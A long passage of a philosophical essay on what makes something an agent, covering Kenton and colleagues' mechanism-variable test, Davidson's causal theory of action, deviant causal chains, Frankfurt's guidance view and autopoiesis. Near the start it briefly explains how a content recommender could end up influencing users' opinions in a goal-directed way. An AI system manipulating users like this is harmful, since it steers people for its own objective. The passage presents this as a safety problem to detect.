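An ordinary causal graph shows that watering affects the grass, but it has no variable for how the grass responds to water. Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the sprinkler example, the sprinkler's mechanism variable is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's is the way it responds to water. If someone replaced the lawn with grass that needs less water, and Mr Jones then watered it less, the graph would need an arrow from the grass's mechanism variable to his policy.

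Researchers who study causation usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, air temperature depends on altitude by the same rule in every country, and levelling a country's mountains would not change that rule. But an agent's policy responds to the rules around it, so Kenton and colleagues identify agents by looking for arrows between mechanism variables.

The arrow from the grass to Mr Jones's policy seems to run backwards in time, since the grass turns green after he waters it. Kenton and colleagues show how such an arrow can arise from ordinary causes when a situation repeats. Their example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. The payout rule affects what the program wins in round one, and those winnings affect its policy in round two. If we leave the first round's winnings out of the graph, an arrow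 runs directly from the payout rule to the policy. If we then treat the two rounds as one, that arrow seems to run backwards.

Arrows between mechanisms can also show a safety problem that an ordinary graph does not. In 2021, Everitt and other researchers suggested that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than real clicks. They argued that it would then have no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But engineers often train such models on users' past clicks. In that case, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender could then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. A model built differently might not create this problem, but the ordinary graph would look the same.

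### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

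P(cheese | chooses right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.3. If someone changes *q* to 0.1, the success probabilities for left and right swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will start choosing left. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

The graph also needs an arrow from the ice, because changing *p* to 0.25 while *q* stays at 0.9 has the same effect. If both change, the mouse should choose right again, since it will usually slip to the left, where the cheese usually is.

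Smaller changes may not reveal the arrow. With *q* at 0.6, choosing right still succeeds 55% of the time and choosing left only 45%, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule.

The mouse also has to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest placing it in the same squares many times and letting it learn from earlier rounds. To intervene on the rule for the cheese, an experimenter changes *q* in every round, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and then records how it chooses. Moving the cheese by hand in one later round is an intervention on an ordinary variable. The mouse can't adapt to that move because it learns only from earlier rounds. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the same difference as intervening before or after the players choose their policies.

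Such experiments can distinguish goals that produce the same behavior in familiar conditions. If the cheese has always been on the right, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that likes going right will behave the same way until someone moves the cheese permanently. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of goal-directedness may not distinguish a true goal from one correlated with it, because the measure uses only the conditions in which the system is observed.

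### Ends and means

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse presumably cares where it ends up only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use two tests to separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Each test cuts a variable off from the things it affects, and the agent can learn about this change.

We can test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by letting a coin toss decide whether it gets the cheese, wherever it is standing. A mouse that wanted to be in a particular square would still adjust its choice if the ice changed, but a mouse that only wants cheese would stop adjusting, which shows that its position was a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there are no effects to remove, and the mouse still responds when *q* changes.

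The other test checks whether the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. Suppose a coin toss decides which square the mouse ends up in, whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in *q*, and it passes if it stops responding. A wooden door that sticks in a damp climate would fail a test like this, because the climate would still affect how it responds to a push even if nothing depended on whether it opened.

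The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanism variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Then test the pair in the other direction.
2. Apply both cutting tests to every arrow between mechanism variables, and mark the arrows that pass.
3. Label a variable as a goal if a marked arrow leaves its mechanism, and as a decision if a marked arrow enters its mechanism.
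4. Assign decisions and goals to the same agent if marked arrows connect them.

The mouse example has six variables, so the first step involves 30 comparisons. The only marked arrow runs from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's rule, so getting the cheese is the goal and choosing left or right is the decision. If no mechanism responds to another, the procedure finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Someone has to supply the variables first, according to the abstract of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*.

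### The thermostat and the frozen policy

By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater started cooling the room. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in the same way. Once training ends and the network's weights are fixed, the policy generally won't change if its actions start having different effects. Training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process passes the test even though the frozen policy fails. They think that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that created them, though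 whether such a process can make its product an agent is a separate question.

These verdicts are stricter than everyday usage and some of the same researchers' later work. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues give reinforcement learning policies as examples of agents and treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can handle. On this view, identifying what adapts and over what period matters more than deciding whether the thermostat counts as an agent.

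### One agent or two?

In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for the highest prediction and the critic aims for accuracy, so neither aims for the reward itself.

Suppose one action opens a door 80% of the time and another opens it 20% of the time. A reward of 1 follows 90% of the time if the door is open and 10% of the time if it is shut. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.74 for the first action and 0.26 for the second, so the actor chooses the first. If someone swaps the actions' effects, an accurate critic's predictions swap too, and the actor changes its choice. But if the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor keeps choosing the same action, even though that action now usually leaves the door shut.

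Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore finds two agents. If the graph leaves out the critic, the procedure finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, though the second is less detailed. Including the critic but treating the actor as an ordinary mechanism is a mistake, because it implies that the system is not trying to influence the door or the reward, when in practice it is trying to influence both.

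In 2022 this was only a plausible claim about the coarser description, but Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved it for a simple actor-critic system like this one. Whatever rules an experimenter sets for how actions affect the state and how the state affects the reward, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour, and the single agent always chooses the action with the higher expected reward. They also prove that if none of the parts' rules ever respond to other rules, the parts can't together form a non-trivial agent, provided the coarser description preserves the information that the parts respond to.

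Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens divided among five countries to test whether a country could count as one agent. Each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from some pollution by their own country but suffered from the world's total. The researchers changed how much citizens wanted to pollute, as a tax might, and tried to predict each country's response by treating it as a single agent with its own goal.

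| Voting method | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when assuming no response |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Choose the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Let a random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The result for total benefit was almost guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' goals gives a goal of exactly the form the researchers assumed for countries. The median vote is a better test, since nothing guaranteed it would fit. When a random citizen decided, treating the country as an agent was worse than assuming it wouldn't respond at all. So the same citizens can form something like an agent under one voting method but not another.

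The choice of variables also affects what counts as a decision or a goal. Suppose someone designs a thermometer. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it includes the blueprint but leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call a choice of variables a frame. Abel and colleagues later did the same when arguing more broadly that agency depends on a frame of reference.

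In a discussion of his post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton said he expected a coarser graph to change how many agents the procedure finds, but not whether it finds any. He had no proof, and this can't hold for every choice of variables, because the procedure can't find a goal in a graph that leaves out everything a decision affects.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof that the procedure works assumes that every agent chooses the best available response in every situation, which real animals and trained systems often don't do. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds a decision as long as the agent's behaviour responds to some available change, though it may then mislabel other variables as decisions. Ties can also cause errors. If *p* is one half, the mouse does equally well either way, and if it switched for no reason, it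 would seem to be responding to something. The proof rules this out by assuming that an agent always breaks ties in the same way.

Another assumption is that the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable. An experimenter can change where the cheese goes, but not how gravity works. Roman Leventov, in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Discovering Agents*, argued that a mechanism on which nobody can intervene is just something the modeller believes. Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the experiment only has to be possible in principle. He thinks the definition is mainly useful for making philosophical arguments clear, not for automatically listing all the agents in an environment. This defence of the definition is reasonable, but it gives up much of the promise of discovering agents from data.

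The agents must also be able to learn about each change. One firm may hear about a new tax before its competitor does, so the same intervention comes before one firm's decision and after the other's. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the mathematics to cases like this, where each agent accounts only for the interventions it can see.

Agents that share a goal cause a different problem. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from what the person does. Marked arrows connect the person's decisions and the robot's to the same goal, so the procedure wrongly assigns them all to one agent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

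Two agents that share a goal do not necessarily count as one agent, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Suppose two friends each choose between two cafés. Both score 2 if they meet at the better café, 1 if they meet at the worse one, and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the worse café, neither can do better by going to the better one alone, so they may keep meeting at the worse one. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the better café. The friends would behave like that agent if each assumed that the other would respond to their choice.

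Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a parent pays a child on Saturday for tidying the child's room during the week, and cares only about how tidy the room is that week. Saturday's payment can't affect how tidy the room already was, so the graph has no path from the payment to the parent's goal. The parent's policy of paying does affect the tidiness, because the child responds to it. The procedure would not label the payment as a decision, since its assumptions exclude agents that use their own policies to influence other agents' policies.

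### Is "would adapt if informed" circular?

People count as agents under this definition because they would usually change their behaviour if told that their actions now had different consequences. It is less clear what it means to inform a system that doesn't understand language. If the system fails to adapt, a defender could always say that nobody had properly informed it. But if anything that changes a system counts as informing it, a mason could inform the rock that the pipe was wider by cementing more stone onto it.

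Repeated rounds let an observer test this without circularity, because the test doesn't require any judgement about what the system believes. Before the experiment, the observer decides what the system can sense, what it can do and how many rounds it gets. The observer then changes a rule and records whether the system's behaviour changes. The result depends on the choices made beforehand, because a mouse might need dozens of rounds to learn about a change and a species might need thousands of generations.

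Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton's post, argued that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing which parts of it count as its policy, and which influences on the policy represent the effects of its actions. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt agreed that the method relies on dividing the variables into two types, but said the bandit example showed how to find a natural division when a situation is repeated. He thought the reflex and the ant's decision were like the thermostat, since both would be different if evolution had happened in a different world.

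MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, later made a similar criticism. They point out that one can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without labelling any variables as mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent only in the version with the labels.

Repetition doesn't fully solve this problem. It works best if a policy stays fixed within each round and changes only between rounds, but Leventov objected that people can change their policy after a single event. For example, someone who burns a hand on a stove may treat every stove differently a second later.

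### Adapting without planning

A system may need only one fixed rule to adapt. Suppose a mouse on the same ice repeats its last choice if that choice led to cheese, and otherwise switches. With *q* at 0.9, it stays with "right" 70% of the time and with "left" 30% of the time, so in the long run it chooses right in 70% of rounds. If *q* changes to 0.1, it chooses right in only 30%. The mouse also passes both cutting tests. If a coin toss decides whether it gets the cheese, or which square it ends up in, it chooses right half the time, however the other rules change.

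This mouse has no model of the squares and remembers only one round. It gets the cheese 58% of the time, while always choosing the better side would get it 70% of the time, so the proof about ideal agents doesn't cover it. But its behaviour adapts to the effects of its actions. An observer who recorded how often it went each way would conclude that its policy had changed, while one who counted the last result as part of the mouse's input would say that only the input had changed.

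The same ambiguity affects look-up tables and any frozen policy with a memory, including language models that adapt to instructions. A table with a row for every history of the game could contain better responses than this mouse's, and its behaviour would adapt to changes in the ice and the cheese. So Kenton and colleagues' test can't distinguish a table from a planner if the table covers enough cases. It does rule out a system like the rock, which behaves the same way whatever results it produces.

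*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition but adds the structural requirement that a system have an outcome model, meaning that it can represent how actions relate to outcomes. This would exclude the mouse with the fixed rule. Adaptation would then be evidence of agency, but not all that agency requires.

A planner with an outcome model could work out a new policy without any practice if someone told it that the heater now cooled the room. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* places systems on a scale from those that execute a fixed procedure to those that generate their own policies as they run. A Kubernetes operator is at the fixed end. It is a program that compares the state of a computer system with the desired state and applies corrections that a developer specified in advance. At the other end, the policy doesn't exist until the system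 produces it, so checking the system's safety requires examining what generates its policies.

Adapting to new conditions doesn't always indicate agency. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies and calls it robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every intervention. In one example, a system that answers questions about the wind stops relying on a weather report once the measurements behind it have changed, and uses other measurements or how likely wind was to begin with instead. The paper notes that its results also apply to systems that are not agents. The wind system adapts to a change in what its evidence means, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition concerns changes in the effects of a system's actions.

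*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by contrast, leaves out the creation process. Its test is whether one can consistently interpret a machine, as it is now, as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Nobody then has to work out what a designer would have done. But the test allows an interpretation in which a machine influences its surroundings even if it has no outputs, and an experimenter who intervened on such a machine would find that it affected nothing.

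Leventov suggested calling the systems that Kenton and colleagues describe "consequentialists", because "agent" already means too many things. The name fits well because their test detects sensitivity to consequences, whether that comes from learning, planning or a designer. Everitt was interested in a narrower group he called "proper agents", which do not merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. He thought people would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and that ants probably would not.

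## Must beliefs and goals cause the action in the right way?

A mouse that repeats whichever choice last led to cheese is sensitive to consequences, but it has no belief about where the cheese is. Many philosophers think an agent must also act because of what it believes and wants, and most of them take this "because" to be causal. Donald Davidson made the best-known case for this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening essay of *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

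Davidson held that whenever people act for a reason, they have a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believe that what they are doing is an action of that kind. The attitude can be a lifelong principle or a passing whim, and they don't have to think the action is worth doing. A man might give in to an urge to drink a can of paint without ever believing it was a good idea.

People often have more reasons for an action than the one they act on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting both a haircut and a cream soda, and believing he can get either from Gus. If he went for the haircut, something must make that the reason he went. Davidson's answer is that his desire for a haircut, together with his belief that he could get one there, caused him to go. Because a person's reason for acting depends on what caused the action, people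 can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to be rid of him, and may be mistaken about which desire led to the poisoning.

The theory therefore requires states that represent how things are and states that set an aim, and both must cause the movement. Later versions add an intention, because, as Michael Bratman pointed out, desires don't settle what we do. You may want clean teeth and know that dentists clean them, but you won't set off for the dentist until you intend to go. In the resulting account, which David Velleman called the "standard story" of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes the body to move.

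### Are reasons really causes?

Davidson was arguing against followers of Wittgenstein such as A. I. Melden, who thought a cause must be logically independent of its effect. A driver who raises an arm is intentionally signalling a turn only if they want to signal, so Melden concluded that the wanting can't be a cause. But a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and the sun and the burn are still separate things. The logical link is between the two descriptions, so the things described can still be cause and effect.

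Others objected that causes imply laws, and that there are no strict laws about what people with given desires will do. Davidson agreed that there are no such laws, but said we don't need to know a law to recognise a cause. Anyone who sees a rock smash a window knows what broke it, even though hardly anyone could predict which blows will break which windows.

Some philosophers prefer to explain actions by their goals rather than their causes. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon consider Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. Health was her reason if she would have eaten the asparagus even without its being delicious, but not without its being healthy. They deny that this depends on her mental states causing her movements. It is hard to see what they are denying, at least if causes are what interventions reveal. If changing only Mary's belief that asparagus is healthy would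 stop her from eating it, a causal graph needs an arrow from that belief to her eating.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for the theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have been a reason for it, but he did not let go intentionally. So a movement can be caused by a fitting reason and still not be an action.

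Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also happen outside the body. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman acted, since he fired on purpose, but he did not kill his victim intentionally in the way he had planned. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action.

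Alfred Mele suggested that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. This seems to rule out the climber's case, because his nervousness comes between the thought and the movement. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in every action. If we count those as parts of the action, we need a reason not to count the nervousness too.

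Another fix requires the movement to be sensitive to what the agent is trying to do. A climber who was letting go on purpose would open his hands wider if the rope stuck to his gloves, and would undo the latch if he noticed that the rope was also fastened at his hips. If his hands were only trembling, their movement would not adjust to either obstacle.

Markus Schlosser requires that the content of an intention, meaning what the person intends to do, explain why this movement happened and not another. He thinks the climber's movement fails this test because nervousness has no content to pass on. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that Schlosser merely stipulates that an intention can't work through its content once nervousness is involved. The objection has some force, because content clearly mattered. The climber trembled at the thought of dropping a man, and a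 harmless thought would have left his grip firm. But the case lacks a match between the content and the movement. If he had intended to let go with his left hand only, or after counting to ten, a deliberate release would have changed accordingly, while the trembling would probably have been much the same.

An intention can't match every detail of the movement it causes. Torbjörn Tännsjö points out that when you kick a ball, your leg makes many small movements that your intention doesn't include. A defender of the matching requirement can reply that you kick the ball intentionally but don't intentionally raise your leg by exactly 12 centimetres. The movement then has to match the intention only in the details the intention specifies.

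For cases like the pigs, Mele and Paul Moser require events to follow the agent's plan. Di Nucci replies that one can always invent another accident that fits the plan. Suppose the gunman plans to hit his victim in the chest and does, but a bulletproof vest stops the bullet and the victim falls on a knife and dies. One could add "killed by the bullet itself" to the plan, but ruling out a few more accidents this way would make the plan more detailed than any real gunman's. In Di Nucci's most extreme case, Ian's bullet follows exactly the path he planned and kills Jen, but only because an invisible superhero grabbed it halfway and steered it. Di Nucci concludes that Ian did not kill Jen, because he did not control the bullet.

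The superhero is also a problem for the sensitivity requirement. If he would have steered the bullet wherever Ian meant it to go, Jen's death was perfectly sensitive to Ian's intention. But people don't excuse someone who fires a guided missile just because the missile steers itself. Perhaps the superhero matters because he is another agent, who could have chosen to let the bullet miss, but then the repair already relies on an idea of what an agent is.

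### Guidance during the act

Harry Frankfurt drew a more radical conclusion in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He thought causal theories were wrong to define an action by what happened before it. In his view, what matters is whether a movement is under the person's guidance while it is happening.

Frankfurt started from purposive behaviour, which adjusts to compensate for anything that would otherwise throw it off course. He held that such behaviour is an action only when you guide it yourself. The widening of your pupils in dim light is purposive, but it isn't an action because a mechanism in your body, rather than you, guides it.

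An agent can guide a movement without adjusting it. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the brake or turn the wheel. He still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Kieran Setiya argues that guidance can be enough for intentional agency even if the agent did not start the movement.

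Frankfurt used spiders to argue that guidance doesn't require intentions. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstructs his reasoning as follows. A spider does some things, such as walking, while other things merely happen to it, such as the wind moving its legs. The same difference exists in human lives. But spiders don't have intentions or deliberate, so intention can't explain the difference in their case, and therefore can't explain it in ours.

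One could question Frankfurt's premise that spiders have no intentions. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* raises the case of *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders, although it also quotes the view that spiders very likely lack intentions made up of concepts. A better target is his claim that the difference between acting and merely moving is the same in spiders and people. Both might guide their movements, but people also do some things for reasons. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places the spider's goal-directed activity above involuntary behaviour but below intentional action. On this view, Frankfurt's argument would show that an agent doesn't need intentions, but not that people can act for reasons without them.

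Guidance can't replace Davidson's theory entirely. Larry guides his steps to the barber's just as well whether he is going for a haircut or a cream soda, so we can't tell from his guidance which reason he acted on. Setiya combines the two ideas by holding that in a simple intentional action, a desire causes the behaviour and continues to guide it towards what the person wants. Di Nucci accepts that intentions, desires and beliefs may play some causal role, but denies that a movement is an action only if states with the right content help cause it.

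As with the pupils, a system can contain a mechanism that corrects its movements without the system itself guiding them. An account of guidance must explain when a mechanism's guidance counts as the agent's own, and it would be circular if guiding were itself an action. Di Nucci tries to avoid this circularity by treating guidance as a passive form of control, an ability to intervene that the agent may never use, but this doesn't determine whether the ability belongs to the agent or the mechanism. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that existing versions of the theory have problems, and turns to Elizabeth Anscombe's view that actions differ inherently from mere movements.

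### Where is the agent?

Causal theories face a similar question, because in the standard story a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where this happens. Melden complained that such a person would be a "helpless victim". Davidson replied that Melden was assuming every cause needs someone to bring it about. Some causes have no agent behind them, including the states of a person that are also that person's reasons for acting.

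This deals with the charge of helplessness, but people sometimes feel that their own desires are working against them. Suppose someone trying to give up smoking goes to the shop because of a craving. The craving is his and gives him a reason to buy cigarettes, yet he may feel that it overpowered him.

*Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He looked for a mental state that does what we think of the agent as doing, which is to review motives and side with some of them, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. The smoker can't consider and reject this desire the way he can his craving, because it drives his considering.

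*Agency and Alienation* rejects the standard story, at least as philosophers usually understand it, and holds that we should look for the agent in the world she inhabits rather than in the workings of her mind. Velleman's solution also doesn't help with simple agents. A spider presumably never reviews its motives, so if it is an agent, something other than the desire Velleman describes must make it one.

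Agent-causal theories hold that the agent causes the action, and that this can't be reduced to causation by the agent's states. Roderick Chisholm gave a classic version in 1964. Clarke recounts in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"* that critics long saw such theories as a prime example of "obscure and panicky metaphysics", because they made agents an exception to the view that only events and states are causes. But many philosophers now take seriously the idea that lasting things of all kinds are causes in their own right.

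That makes agent causation less mysterious, but also less useful for identifying agents. If acid can cause a hole, the rock can cause the blocked pipe, and we still have to say what makes the climber different from the rock. The agent-causal theorist may be right about what kind of thing a cause is, but an experimenter would still have to look at the agent's states to find out why it did one thing rather than another.

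### Owning the mechanism

Even a thermostat with a dial has the structure that Davidson requires. Its sensor reading represents the temperature, its setting fixes an aim, and together they switch on the heater. But the thermostat has no belief that could serve a different aim. Someone who believes that a café is on the left will turn left if they want coffee and right if they want to avoid the owner. If beliefs and aims must be able to combine like this, thermostats are not agents, and neither are bacteria, which have no separate state that sets an aim. The condition may also exclude some spiders.

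Some accounts of a minimal agent don't require reasons. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, requires only that the mechanism behind an action be the agent's own. He argues that a system comes to own its mechanism by learning, and illustrates this with a program that defends a wall. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves that way, and the program has to move the same way to block it. The program doesn't represent reasons or intentions. It has two responses to each arrow, which both start with a weight of 1, and it chooses each response with a probability proportional to its weight. In the simplest version, every successful block adds 1 to the weight of the response used. After eight successes with the right-pointing arrow, the weights are 9 and 1, so the program has a 90% chance of responding correctly to that arrow.

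Räz compares this program with two others that can't learn. One has the correct responses built in and blocks every attack from the start, while the other always moves at random and blocks half of them. He denies that either is an agent, because the designers determine the first program's moves and chance determines the second's. He doesn't count the learning program's first moves as actions either, but he counts its later moves as rudimentary actions because its weights result from its own interactions with the attacker.

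The designers still chose the learning rule and the possible responses. Räz acknowledges this and suggests giving the program more control over its own structure and learning. Copying the trained weights into a second machine would raise a bigger difficulty. Both machines would respond to arrows in the same way, but only one would have learned to do so.

The learning requirement also conflicts with Frankfurt's view of spiders. Walking is the sort of thing Frankfurt counts as the spider's own doing, but a spider that inherits its walking routine has not learned the mechanism behind it. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* offers a different account of ownership, which would include such routines. On this account, a system moves itself when one of its parts causes the movement, and that part has the function of producing behaviour that serves the function of the whole. This could apply to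 robots and teams as well as animals. However, it also seems to count the widening of your pupils as self-movement, since that helps you see. The account also requires the whole system to have a function. A robot can get one from its designers, but a spider has no designer, so its function has to come from what it is to be a living thing.

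## Must an agent maintain itself?

Some biologists and philosophers think a living thing such as a spider has goals of its own because it constantly wears out and has to rebuild itself. On this view, a system that doesn't maintain itself is not an agent, however well it controls its surroundings.

### Parts that make one another

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the components that carry out those processes. The components also form a boundary, which makes the system a distinct thing in space. In a living cell, enzymes help make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces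 cars rather than itself.

In *Biological Organization* (2024), Bich describes such systems as both open and closed. A cell must take in matter and energy, but it makes the components that use them. Bich thinks the early theorists left this idea of organisational closure too abstract. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others later developed it using constraints, which are structures that channel a process and stay the same while it lasts. Examples include a pipe that carries water from a pond to a tank and an enzyme that holds two molecules in place until they react.

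Over longer periods, pipes rust and enzymes break down. The water does nothing to replace the pipe, whereas a cell uses some of its constraints to replace others. Suppose a cell needs enzyme A to make B, B to make C, and C to make A. If it lost any one of them, it would eventually lose all three. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue that such mutual dependence is characteristic of living things.

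### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), based their definition of agency on these ideas. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction according to a norm of its own. They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient, and apply them to five cases.

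| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first condition excludes anything whose boundary depends on an observer. A desk, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think most robots are similar. In their view, a robot's parts hold together mechanically, but it counts as a unit mainly because its designer or user judges it to be one. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. This shows that some agents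 must have boundaries that don't depend on an observer, but not that all agents must.

The second condition was harder to state. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation, meaning that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. Supplying the energy can't be the criterion, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistical measures of influence also fail, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often has to choose which factors are conditions and which are ordinary variables. Kenton and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness, since it finds agents only after somebody has labelled the mechanisms.

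The third condition excludes the tremor, which comes from the person but serves no norm of theirs.

Even the bacterium's status as an agent is less certain than the table suggests. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that its swimming must depend on its metabolism, but the *E. coli* in Lee and McShea's data swam towards a chemical they couldn't use as food. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about useful mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism, such as reflexes. In a note, however, they treat any subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's current state as an external constraint on the agent. On that view, much of what bacteria do wouldn't count as agency.

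Other researchers doubt that the conditions belong together. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) argues that how a system starts an act is a separate question from how it draws its own boundary. It also reports Simon McGregor's complaint that the definition is hard to express mathematically.

### Can things go badly for a flame?

The norm is the most important of the three conditions, and the argument for tying it to self-maintenance runs roughly as follows.

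1. A living thing exists only as long as its own activity maintains the conditions it needs.
2. Its activity therefore matters to the living thing itself, whether or not anyone is watching.
3. So there are things it ought to do, and it can succeed or fail at them.
4. Systems that don't maintain themselves have no such standard. Theirs come from designers, users or observers.

The first step is true, but it is also true of a candle flame. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, explain that a flame sustains itself by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, vaporising wax, and setting up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste. They accept that a flame therefore has a norm. They deny only that its parts have functions, because it has no distinct structures that contribute in different ways, as a cell's membrane and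 enzymes do.

If the argument works, something can go badly for a flame when a person opens a window. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject the argument or restrict it. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept that the flame has a norm and still deny that it is an agent, since it doesn't seem to modulate its exchange with the air to suit its needs. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, restrict the argument to networks of mutually dependent constraints and describe the status of simpler systems as controversial. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a more basic objection. He argues that autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up that same reaction, has the defining features of autopoiesis but no purpose, and that closure, however defined, doesn't specify what the norms are.

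The argument is weakest where it moves from the first step to the third. "The bacterium must find food or it will die" has the same form as "the dam must hold or the lake will drain", and nobody concludes from the second that the lake ought to do anything. A defender can reply that the bacterium, unlike the lake, is active, and that its activity persists because of its own effects. This difference is real and helps explain why the activity continues, but it doesn't make continuing good for the bacterium unless we already assume that existing is good for it. That assumption is easy to grant for an animal that can suffer, but for a bacterium it is very close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

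Self-maintenance may still help us decide which goal to attribute to a system. Any behaviour is consistent with some goal, as Abel and colleagues pointed out, so we need a principled way of choosing one. The conditions under which a system can go on existing are at least not an arbitrary choice. Mossio and colleagues see this as an advantage over the cybernetic account, which counts any state that a system returns to after a disturbance as a goal, and therefore struggles to exclude a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

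### Octopuses and companies

A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. She cleans them, keeps water moving over them and drives off predators. She is clearly pursuing a goal, yet if her own survival were her only norm, she would be failing at it.

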